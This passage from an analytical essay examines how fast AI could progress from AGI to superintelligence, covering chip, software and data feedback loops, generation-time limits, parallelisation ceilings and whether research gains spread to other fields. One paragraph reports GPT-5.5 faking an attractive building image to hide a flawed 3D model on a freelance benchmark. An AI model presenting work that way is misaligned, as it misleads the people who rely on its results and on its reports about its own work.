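AI's gains also depend on how well people have already tuned the code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the system's announcement, reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The model's quality improved too, so some of the gain may have come from a better training method. Leading AI developers have large teams working on efficiency, so they probably have less room for improvement than Klarna did.

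Even so, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model analysed traffic, looked for badly distributed work and rewrote the kernels that run OpenAI's models for customers. The new kernels cut the total cost of serving the models by 20%, so the same budget now serves 1.25 times as much.

Sol also improved its own draft model, a small network that guesses several tokens ahead so that the main model can check the guesses in parallel. Each correct guess saves a slow step, and the checking uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's design, then launched the training and dealt with hardware failures and instability. This work raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

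If the two gains are separate, they multiply to about 1.44, so OpenAI could run 44% more AI researchers on the same chips. This is about half a doubling, or a little over two months of software progress at the 4.5-month pace. Neither gain speeds up training runs, because both apply to running finished models.

AI is getting better at this kind of work. The Decoder reports that Sol scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of AI research, which include kernel optimisation. But each success leaves less waste for the next model to remove. A feedback loop based only on better chip utilisation would therefore eventually stop, even if the models kept improving.

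Algorithmic efficiency has no such nearby limit. Nobody knows the minimum amount of arithmetic a task needs, and people learn from far fewer examples than today's models, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. The distinction matters for estimates based on falling prices, such as Tadepalli's. Better utilisation also makes models cheaper to run, so some of the past decline in price may have come from gains that can't continue for long.

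### Three loops with different delays

A larger supply of chips would avoid the limit on utilisation. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, which differ in how long an improvement takes to reach the AI systems that do the next round of research.

| Loop | What AI improves | What has to happen before the improvement helps | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
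| Software | Algorithms, data and code | The company installs the new code or trains a new model | Days to months |
| Chip design | The computing power of each chip | Factories make the new chips and data centres install them | A year or more |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Companies build new factories and the machines inside them | Two to five years |

AlphaEvolve's results show the difference between the first two delays. By May 2025, Google had been using AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for over a year. AlphaEvolve had also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, called TPUs, but that change was not yet in use because it was meant for an "upcoming" chip. A year later, Jeff Dean described an AlphaEvolve circuit, apparently the same one, as part of Google's "next-generation" TPUs.

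A better chip design also improves only the chips that factories make afterwards. Suppose a company's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, from 1 unit to 2.5 and then to 6.25. If a new design doubles the power of every chip the company adds in the second year, those chips contribute 7.5 units instead of 3.75, for a total of 10. After two years the company has 1.6 times as much computing power as it would have had without the design, but it gained nothing in the first year. An algorithm that was twice as efficient would almost immediately have doubled what all the company's chips could do, including those it already had.

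Better chip designs could still matter a great deal in a longer takeoff, because they get more computing power from each wafer. If EUV lithography machines become the limit on chip production around 2028 or 2029, as Patel expects, doubling the computing power from each wafer will be as useful as doubling the number of machines.

The evidence that AI can help is promising but limited. Google DeepMind says that engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve to optimise the design of future TPUs, but it doesn't say how much faster the finished chips will be. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. In chip manufacturing, a company called Substrate used AlphaEvolve to run lithography simulations, which predict how a pattern will print on a wafer, several times faster. Substrate can now simulate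 larger areas of advanced chips, but faster simulation doesn't speed up the printing itself.

### When the loops reinforce each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network in which progress in one kind of research makes other kinds more productive. Better software and better chips both increase the supply of AI labour, which can then improve both further. AI also raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

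A simplified version with only the two research loops shows why hardware matters. Let f be the share of research tasks in a field that AI does, and let r be the returns to research effort in that field, as before. Doubling the supply of AI labour then leads to f × r doublings in the quality of the field's technology. The supply of AI labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by the power of the chips, so the two contributions add up, and growth accelerates if:

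(f for software × r for software) + (f for hardware × r for hardware) > 1

Suppose r is 0.8 for software, which is too low for the software loop to keep accelerating by itself. The history of Moore's law suggests an r of about 5 for hardware, since chip density doubled roughly five times for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the software research and only 5% of the hardware research, multiplying each r by AI's share of the research gives a total of 0.8 + 0.25, or 1.05. That is just above the 1 needed to keep accelerating, so a small contribution from chip research could be enough to sustain the loop.

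The full model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives similarly low thresholds. In it, growth becomes explosive if AI takes over 13% of the tasks in every sector, while at 8% the economy's long-run growth rate only doubles. The effect rises steeply because each round of improvement adds to the next, as in the simplified model of Naam's estimate, where the total grows without limit as g approaches 1. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy several times as far toward the threshold as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services.

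In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and within six years growth reaches a singularity, the point at which output in the model becomes infinite. That can't happen in reality, so the six-year figure is best read as a sign of how fast growth could become before the model stops applying.

The low thresholds depend on Davidson and colleagues' assumption that human and AI tasks combine as in the borderline case from the previous section, where a scarce input slows progress but never caps it. If human tasks are harder to do without than this assumes, each extra unit of AI labour adds less than the last, and growth gradually slows. Davidson and colleagues find that AI can overcome this by taking over new tasks quickly enough, and Chan and colleagues accept that this could happen in principle. Growth would then stay explosive only if AI kept taking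 over tasks after reaching 13%.

The estimate for hardware may also be a poor guide to a takeoff. The 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law took more than four decades, which gave companies time to train specialists and learn how to divide the work. AI could bring an equally large increase in months. Epoch AI argues that the difficulty of splitting research into parallel tasks may then limit progress much more than it has in the past. If so, r would be well below 5 in a takeoff, and in the example AI would have to do more than 5% of hardware research to reach the threshold.

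On the other hand, Ord points out that models of this kind usually measure gains in AI's efficiency but not in its intelligence. He calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. That is a good reason to think software progress could have a stronger effect than it does in the model, but it doesn't remove the delay in making chips.

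The threshold determines whether growth will accelerate, but not how soon. Davidson and colleagues say that if the loops are only just strong enough, runaway growth in output could take many decades. Their column also lists physical limits on building compute among the factors that will determine how fast this happens. If a new chip design takes a year to reach data centres, the chip-design loop could complete at most about one cycle in a one-year takeoff. That loop would matter much more if the software loop slowed and the step from AGI to superintelligence took five or ten years.

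### What AI could do for construction

As long as chips are scarce, faster construction would bring only a limited gain. Epoch AI estimates that 12 million to 16 million of the 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were already running. If AI managers had eliminated installation delays, all 20 million would have been running, or 1.25 to 1.7 times as many. Like better utilisation, this would be a one-off gain.

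Some of it looks achievable, since an AI project manager could order parts earlier, find clashes between contractors' schedules and redesign a building around a late component. xAI's 122-day construction of Colossus shows how much time good organisation can save, although moving into an existing factory building also helped. But AI can't shorten a legally required consultation or make a supplier deliver a turbine it hasn't built.

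Chip factories have less slack to remove. Patel assumes that an EUV machine already runs 90% of the time, so perfect scheduling and maintenance would increase its output by only 11%. Larger gains would require faster machines, fewer passes for each wafer or more computing power from each finished chip. AI might find ways to achieve all of these, but a wafer takes months to go through an advanced factory, so engineers may wait that long for the full result of an experiment. Engineers can test parts of the process sooner, and better simulations could reduce the number of tests they need.

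Robots would help most where a shortage of workers delays construction. Factories would first have to make the robots, which would add another delay. The robots would also need far more skill than today's. Installing equipment in a chip factory is much harder than folding laundry, which Erdil expects robots to do at about human speed by the end of 2027.

Few people have worked out how much time all this could save. Denain and Ho argue that debates about AI's future have focused on how capable AI will become and neglected how hard particular technologies are to build. They propose choosing a technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and estimating how long the technology would take to build. Their examples are more distant technologies, such as molecular manufacturing and swarms of solar collectors around the Sun, but the method would work equally well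 for chip factories.

To answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent, Denain and Ho suggest first considering what a billion AI systems that only match top human experts could build within a few years. Smarter systems could build those things too. They also note that engineers have sometimes worked out what was possible long before anyone built it. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that a liquid-fuel rocket could reach space, and one did 41 years later. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful examples, so these show only that such analysis can work.

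The only public analysis of this kind they know of is Damon Binder's study of energy. Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that its capacity could double within weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, for example, one gigawatt would become 64 gigawatts in 24 weeks, as much power as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

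This result suggests that electricity would be a weak limit once capable robots are plentiful, but it has little bearing on chips. Solar panels are far simpler than EUV machines, which depend on a few highly specialised suppliers. An equivalent study for chips would estimate how long a large workforce of expert-level AI engineers and robots would take to raise ASML's output from about 70 machines a year to 700, or to develop a replacement that is easier to build.

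## How quickly one generation of AI can follow another

Improving software doesn't require new factories, but each round of the software feedback loop still takes time. Researchers have to find an improvement, test it, train a model that uses it and use that model in the next round. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and epidemics.

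Generation time differs from doubling time, which depends on both how long each round takes and how much it adds. A company that quadruples the quality of its software once a year has the same doubling time as one that doubles it every six months. But the second company can start using a better model halfway through the year, which matters a lot if better models speed up the next round.

Suppose superintelligence requires a thousandfold improvement in software and the company has one year. With three-month rounds, the company would have only four, and each would have to make the software about 5.6 times better on average. With one-month rounds, it would have twelve, and each would only have to make the software about 1.8 times better on average.

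### Why the curve can't go vertical

Most models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous. In their simplest form, capability A grows according to:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here k and p are constants. If p is above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The standard growth equation for AI software takes this form once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Then p equals 1 + λ − β, so the equation produces a singularity whenever the returns to research effort, r, are above 1.

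Ord objects that this leaves out the generation time. He compares the loop to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker, where the noise builds up in steps because the sound has to cross the room before the microphone picks it up again. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is short enough to ignore, but in AI research a step can last months.

If no round can take less than three months, at most 40 rounds fit into a decade. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, however large the individual gains. A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, which is possible only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. The gains also have to add up to more than any fixed limit. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If Tₙ is the length of round n and ΔAₙ is the gain it brings:

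singularity if and only if T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the rounds last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so even enormous gains produce no singularity. If round n lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, their total length is finite, and a singularity occurs even if the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

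In Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, the first four would take the same time as before, but the pace would then stay at four doublings a year.

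| Improvement in speed | Rounds can shrink without limit | No round takes less than three months |
|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 1,000-fold | 4.0 years | 5.25 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 4.0 years | 7.75 years |
| Infinite | 4.0 years | Never |

In the last column, computers still become 16 times faster every year. Rounds of fixed length can also bring ever larger gains. If four three-month rounds improved AI by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256, it would be about 33,000 times better after a year, without a singularity. Ord adds that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, along with many of the same dangers.

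The theorem is therefore no argument against a short step from AGI to superintelligence, but it matters more for forecasts in which the last stages take only weeks. In Chan and colleagues' example, software doubles in quality nine times in 17 months because the later doublings are quick. If each round brought one doubling and took at least three months, nine doublings would take about 29 months.

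Ord thinks a minimum generation time is quite likely. In that case, growth would accelerate while AI took over from human researchers, then settle at a fast but steady rate, and level off as AI approached some other limit. Some self-improvement loops take only seconds, such as when an agent rewrites the software tools around it. But this leaves the underlying model unchanged, so he expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly.

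Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, finds a related limit with a continuous model that includes a delay. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a number R that compares how much a small gain in capability helps later research with how much harder further progress becomes. If R is above 1, the effect of a small gain grows from cycle to cycle. However much research effort a company adds, the rate of that growth can't exceed:

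ln(R) / τ

where τ is the length of the cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can double at most every six months. Shortening the cycle raises this limit, but adding researchers doesn't.

Progress can still be fast even when its acceleration is limited. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes 0.45 years, less than one six-month cycle, because gains from earlier cycles have already made research far more productive. He chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate a rapid transition, so the figure isn't a forecast.

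### What fills a cycle today

Developers run experiments, carry out the main training run, do post-training and check the result between one model and the next. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the rest went to smaller experiments, artificial training data and basic research. These shares don't show how long each stage took, because researchers can work on the next model while the current one trains.

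In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, March 2025), Tom Davidson put the gap between frontier models at one to two years, including about three months for the training run. In a hypothetical 15-month cycle, with 12 months of research followed by three months of training, AI that made the research ten times faster would shorten the cycle to 4.2 months if training took as long as before. The cycle would be only about 3.6 times faster, and training would take up most of it.

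Releases now come much closer together. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March and GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. These gaps of four to eight weeks are shorter than a three-month training run. But they may also be much shorter than the generation time, because a company can develop several models at once. The delay that matters for the feedback loop is the time from when a model starts helping with research to when its discoveries improve a successor that also helps with research.

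Safety checks can add to this delay. In September 2026, for example, METR published a summary of its predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Checks before a public release needn't delay the next generation, since companies can use new models internally first. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before internal use as well. A two-week evaluation would add little to a six-month cycle but would lengthen a one-month cycle by about half.

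Outsiders can only estimate most of these delays. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### How long a training run should be

Training runs have been getting longer, which adds to the time between generations. In July 2025 Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

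There is an economic reason for this to stop. A developer that starts a run commits itself to the methods and chips available at the time. If it starts later, it can use better ones, but it has less time left before any given deadline. When methods and chips together improve at a rate g, Epoch AI's calculation gives the best length for a run as:

L = 1/g

With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips offering 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4. The best length for a training run is then about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI estimated that frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

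On that trend, runs would last about seven months by the end of 2026. Chan and colleagues' figure of three months or more also relies on Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, so neither figure measures the latest runs.

The same formula suggests that training runs would get much shorter during a fast takeoff. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and chips didn't improve at all, the best length for a run would fall to about 33 days. A company that trained for nine months would end up with a model built on very outdated methods. Three months is therefore a poor estimate of the shortest possible round, and the last column of the table above probably underestimates the speed of a takeoff in which software improves that quickly.

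### Improving a model without starting again

Developers can also produce a new generation of AI without a new pretraining run. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone.

It is not clear that repeated post-training on the same base model could sustain a whole takeoff. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki describes post-training as drawing out abilities a model already gained in pretraining. If he is right, the gains from repeated post-training will eventually shrink, and the company will need a better base model. According to thezvi, OpenAI resumed improving its base models, starting with GPT-5.3.

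Retraining also takes less time and computation than it used to. Volunteers compete to train the small language model NanoGPT to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 successive improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At a much larger scale, the AI company Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $500,000, according to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026).

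On the same chips, a 50-fold gain in training efficiency could in principle cut a 90-day run to less than two days, but the resulting model would be no better. To get a better one, the company has to use some of that gain for more training, which leaves less for shortening the run.

In Forethought's analysis, Davidson estimates how much retraining slows the acceleration. He assumes that, without retraining, software has to double in quality about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, training also has to take half as long for the whole cycle to go twice as fast. This requires a sixth doubling, which the company uses to train an equally capable model in half the time. Acceleration therefore takes only about 20% longer. The effect is larger in an extreme case where one doubling would be enough without retraining, because retraining raises the requirement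 to two.

Davidson's simulations give much longer delays. They start when AI research is fully automated and software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months the simulated software takes to become infinitely good, which stands in for the end of the explosion.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run took 30 days | First training run took 100 days |
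|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The simulations assume that automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. The simpler calculation assumes that companies have gradually shortened their runs as progress sped up. Retraining would therefore delay a sudden takeoff much more than a gradual one. Davidson concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless runs get shorter beforehand, or post-training and lower running costs bring large gains without retraining.

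With software doubling every month and no new chips, Epoch AI's formula gives a best run length of about 44 days, which is closer to the 30-day column than to those for longer runs. However, the simulated company keeps training the same model and so retains the benefit of earlier training. If a company had to start from scratch each time, the delays could be longer than the table shows.

### How many researchers can work at once

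A company with millions of AI researchers also has to find enough work for them to do at the same time, and the economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that the amount of such work is always limited. Unlike a second car factory, which can double the supply of cars, a second research team adds little if it makes the same discoveries as the first. In the standard growth equation, which allows for some duplication, each doubling of the workforce still speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is.

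In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds it implausible that adding researchers could speed up research without limit. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible changes, make them and test them, probably several times. He therefore caps the gains from adding researchers at a level that depends on "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. If a company could coordinate only 100,000 AI researchers, it would gain nothing from running 20 million.

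The speed at which one generation of AI can follow another is limited partly by experiments, because many computations have to wait for earlier ones. Each adjustment to a neural network during training starts from the result of the previous one. If a run makes 500,000 adjustments and each takes ten seconds, the run lasts 58 days. Once every adjustment is as fast as the chips allow, extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make any of them finish sooner.

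The need to coordinate also limits how much adding researchers can speed up progress. AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread out across promising ideas. Trammell expects them to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. The limit could therefore rise sharply when AI takes over the research. But copies of one model also share its blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

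The jump could speed up research a great deal. For progress to keep accelerating, though, the ceiling has to go on rising. Suppose the ceiling limits research and doubles m times for each doubling of software quality, where m is no more than 1. Putting this into the standard growth equation gives the condition for continued acceleration:

m × r > 1

m has to be above 0.83 if r is 1.2, but only above 0.53 if r is 1.9. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore not enough to predict an explosion, because the ceiling might rise too slowly.

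Trammell notes that the ceiling applies to the number of researchers. It would matter less if most progress came from AI researchers becoming more intelligent or developing better judgement. He doesn't claim that the ceiling will necessarily delay an explosion, since researchers have barely studied how fast it rises.

He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise that limit. Studying the 82 past improvements to NanoGPT could be an easier check. If most of them work independently of the others, many agents could have found them at the same time, but if each builds on the one before, a larger team would have saved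 much less time.

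## Whether skill at AI research carries over to every other field

A superintelligence has to be far better than people at every cognitive task, and AI research is only one of them. A company could speed up its research tenfold and end up with systems that are excellent at mathematics and programming but little better than today's at negotiating a contract or running a hospital. The step from AGI to superintelligence isn't complete until AI is far better than people even in the fields where it improves most slowly, so faster research shortens the step only if the gains spread to those fields.

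### Why mathematics and code lead

In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, describes how developers use this. A model produces many problems and answers, a program keeps the answers that pass its checks, and later models train on them. For longer tasks, developers build practice environments that work like video games, in which a model tries actions and earns points for good outcomes. Because the games run on computers, a model can play them an enormous number of times. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours this way.

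The checker's accuracy matters most for the hardest problems. Suppose a model gets 1% of its answers right. Out of 1,000 attempts, a perfect checker keeps only the ten correct answers. A checker that also lets through 5% of the wrong ones keeps about 50 mistakes, so a model trained on the kept answers would learn mostly from errors.

Automatic checks of other kinds of work can be much worse than that. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. People compare the results with a professional's work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the Center also tried AI judges, which gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive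 picture of a building while its 3D model was flawed. A judge would have had to open the model in design software to notice, and AI agents are still bad at using it.

In other fields the feedback is reliable but slow. A drug trial can take years. A manager who changes a company's strategy may also wait years for the result, and can't go back and try the other strategy. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes two tasks he gave Claude Fable 5.2. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard into a games console, and could see straight away that it had worked. He also asked it to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year. Fable considered 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to find upcoming park and water projects that equipment sellers might want to know about. It will take up to a year to find out whether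 anyone pays for this.

### The shortage of data

When a model can't practise a task and have its attempts reliably checked, it has to learn from examples of people doing that task. Developers have already used much of the good text on the internet. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson accepts that limited data is already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs.

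Today's models also have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need many more examples than a person does to learn the same thing. Transformer points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more data to train its self-driving cars. The comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager has already spent about 17 years learning how the physical world behaves.

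Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance group GovAI, thinks better sample efficiency wouldn't be enough, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist. People keep a lot of what they know about their work in their heads, and some of the data would have to come from studies nobody has run. Even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, Reed suspects the first attempt to train on months of recordings would fail and developers would need more time to learn how to use them. He expects many such small delays to add several years to a takeoff.

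Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that the need for human expertise severely limits how fast his company can make them. To build tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions, for example, it needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few good ones to hire. Before the mathematical results of autumn 2026 made him expect much faster progress, Dwarkesh Patel suspected that AI would need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" (records of experts at work) in every field.

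AI companies have money to spend on the problem. They buy billions of dollars' worth of data a year from outside suppliers and, by some guesses, use about 20% of their compute to generate more. Davidson expects this to work, but money helps more with hiring experts than with speeding up a five-year study.

### Why Davidson thinks the loop would survive

Davidson concedes at the start of his Forethought analysis that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Models still don't generalise well from reinforcement learning, so companies may have to record their researchers' screens and build practice environments for most parts of the job. The rest of his argument is about what happens once AI can do the research.

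He argues that from that point, the software feedback loop doesn't need a growing supply of data. Better software means getting the same ability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

Much of the measured improvement in AI software may actually come from better data. Developers have improved their data largely by drawing on human skill, filtering out bad writing and hiring specialists. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the specialists, it will have to create better data than any that exists. Davidson thinks it can do this by spending a long time on each example, or by setting itself problems that are easier to check than to solve, but he expects improvement to be harder than it is today.

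He also expects what he calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist for the replacement, and the system may understand its own invention less well than it understands the transformer. It could write the missing tutorials itself, but this takes work, and models often learn less from artificial text than from human text.

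Davidson argues that a shortage of data slows every stage of progress by about the same proportion, so each stage can still be shorter than the one before. The table illustrates this with four stages that, without the shortage, would each take two-thirds as long as the previous one.

| Stage | No shortage | Every stage takes 50% longer | The delay factor grows by half at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
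| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 5.3 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 5.3 months | 18 months |
| Total | 2.4 years | 3.6 years | 6 years |

The third column shows Davidson's case, in which progress still accelerates. In the last column, the shortage makes the first stage take 1.5 times as long, the second 2.25 times, and so on, just enough to cancel the acceleration. His conclusion depends on the delay staying roughly proportional to the length of each stage.

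Davidson has a good reason to think the delay from the paradigm tax will shrink, because an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could pick up a new technique from a short description. He has less evidence about data quality. It may be harder to tell whether a new example is really better as AI gets further beyond the best human work, particularly in fields where no program can check. In his favour, developers in many areas already use data close to the level of top experts, and progress in those areas may not have slowed. He would be surprised if data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

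### Learning from fewer examples

Davidson expects automated AI researchers to discover a way of learning that needs as few examples as people do, or fewer. His argument that superhuman AI research would lead to superhuman ability in other fields relies on this discovery, which nobody has made yet. With such a method, AI companies could collect the data they need quite quickly. If a thousand people in a given job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI could learn from more than 300 years of experience. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

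By his estimates, data problems could stretch a one-year intelligence explosion to as long as two years, and the spread to most other work would take another year. That total of up to three years is much closer to Reed's view than their disagreement suggests.

A common objection is that an AI trained in a data centre would fail in the messier world outside. Davidson replies that people confuse a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn both. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory. AI companies would have an advantage over evolution, because they could test each new algorithm on unfamiliar software, games and a few real jobs, and keep the ones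 that transferred best.

This is the most convincing part of his case, since people show that a single way of learning can cover a huge range of subjects with little data. But the machine examples are well-known successes, and methods that worked on only one kind of problem get less attention. AlphaZero could also practise against itself because it had the exact rules of each game, whereas nobody can write down exact rules for how a hospital works.

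The human example also doesn't show how soon AI would find such an algorithm. Davidson is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people, because it is unclear how much language models' sample efficiency has improved. He thinks one of several other routes will probably work, such as models that learn on the job from what is in their working memory, or a completely new approach that AI finds through a massive search.

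Reed thinks automated researchers will be worst at finding new paradigms, and tests of current systems give him some support. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had just developed, which the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. In a larger experiment, 936 AI agents chose their own hypotheses and wrote 936 studies, mostly about AI, over 12 weeks. Their studies scored higher than recent human papers for rigour and clarity, but only 20% of them introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 89% of the human papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*. Systems able to automate all of AI research would have to be more inventive than these, so these results are better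 evidence of how far away such systems are than of what they could discover.

Evidence conflicts on how efficiently current models learn. In July 2026 Epoch AI had models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly and found little sign that they learned from experience. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts models in unfamiliar environments and counts how many actions they need to work out what to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, as saying that the model beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels. Astra may have done better partly because it is a newer model. But solving a small puzzle in one sitting is also easier than getting better at a job over months, which is what Davidson's argument requires.

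Access to the data could be another obstacle. Many companies owe their success to knowledge that their competitors lack, and they may refuse to share it with an AI developer. Davidson suggests that a developer could train a separate AI for each company and promise not to use it anywhere else. He accepts that AI would learn more slowly this way than from pooled data, and that companies might not trust the promise.

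An AI that learned accountancy from recordings of ordinary accountants might only become as good as they are, however many recordings it had. A superintelligence has to be vastly better than the best accountants. Three centuries of experience might be enough for an AI to surpass anyone with a 40-year career, if it learned from that experience as well as a person would. But in fields where success depends on trying new things, it would still have to wait for the results.

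### How research could accelerate without the rest

Cunningham and colleagues work out what would happen if AI's gains didn't spread. They divide AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help it find better algorithms, and broad capabilities, which help it do valuable work across the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so the loop can keep accelerating whatever happens to the broad ones. How fast those grow depends on how much of each improvement in algorithms reaches them, which economists call pass-through:

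growth in broad capability = growth in algorithmic efficiency × pass-through

If pass-through stays constant, broad capability accelerates along with the algorithms. But suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 20% less time than the last, and pass-through falls by 30% with each doubling. By the tenth doubling, algorithms would be improving about 7.5 times as fast as at the start, but broad capability would be growing at only 30% of its original rate. Anyone who judged the takeoff by progress inside the laboratory would think it was nearly over, even though progress in most other fields was slowing.

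Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that pass-through would fall, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while a lack of data could hold AI back elsewhere. They admit that this division is too simple. Faster progress in narrow capabilities would probably include much of mathematics and programming, which are useful in themselves, and some of the gains might later spread to fields where work is harder to check.

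Progress could be uneven within AI research too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing new kinds of network. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the compute. If AI makes one 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. They call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt", and it ends unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

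The learning algorithm Davidson hopes for would instead raise pass-through. If automated researchers found a way for AI to learn any job from a few examples, that one advance would improve AI in almost every field. How long the step takes therefore depends partly on what the researchers work on. A company that told them to minimise the cost of training might get a large but narrow gain. It would have a better chance of a broad gain if it made them test every idea on unfamiliar kinds of work.

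### How AI does on real work

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested this on its own employees' jobs by giving six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It attempted each task once, without human help.

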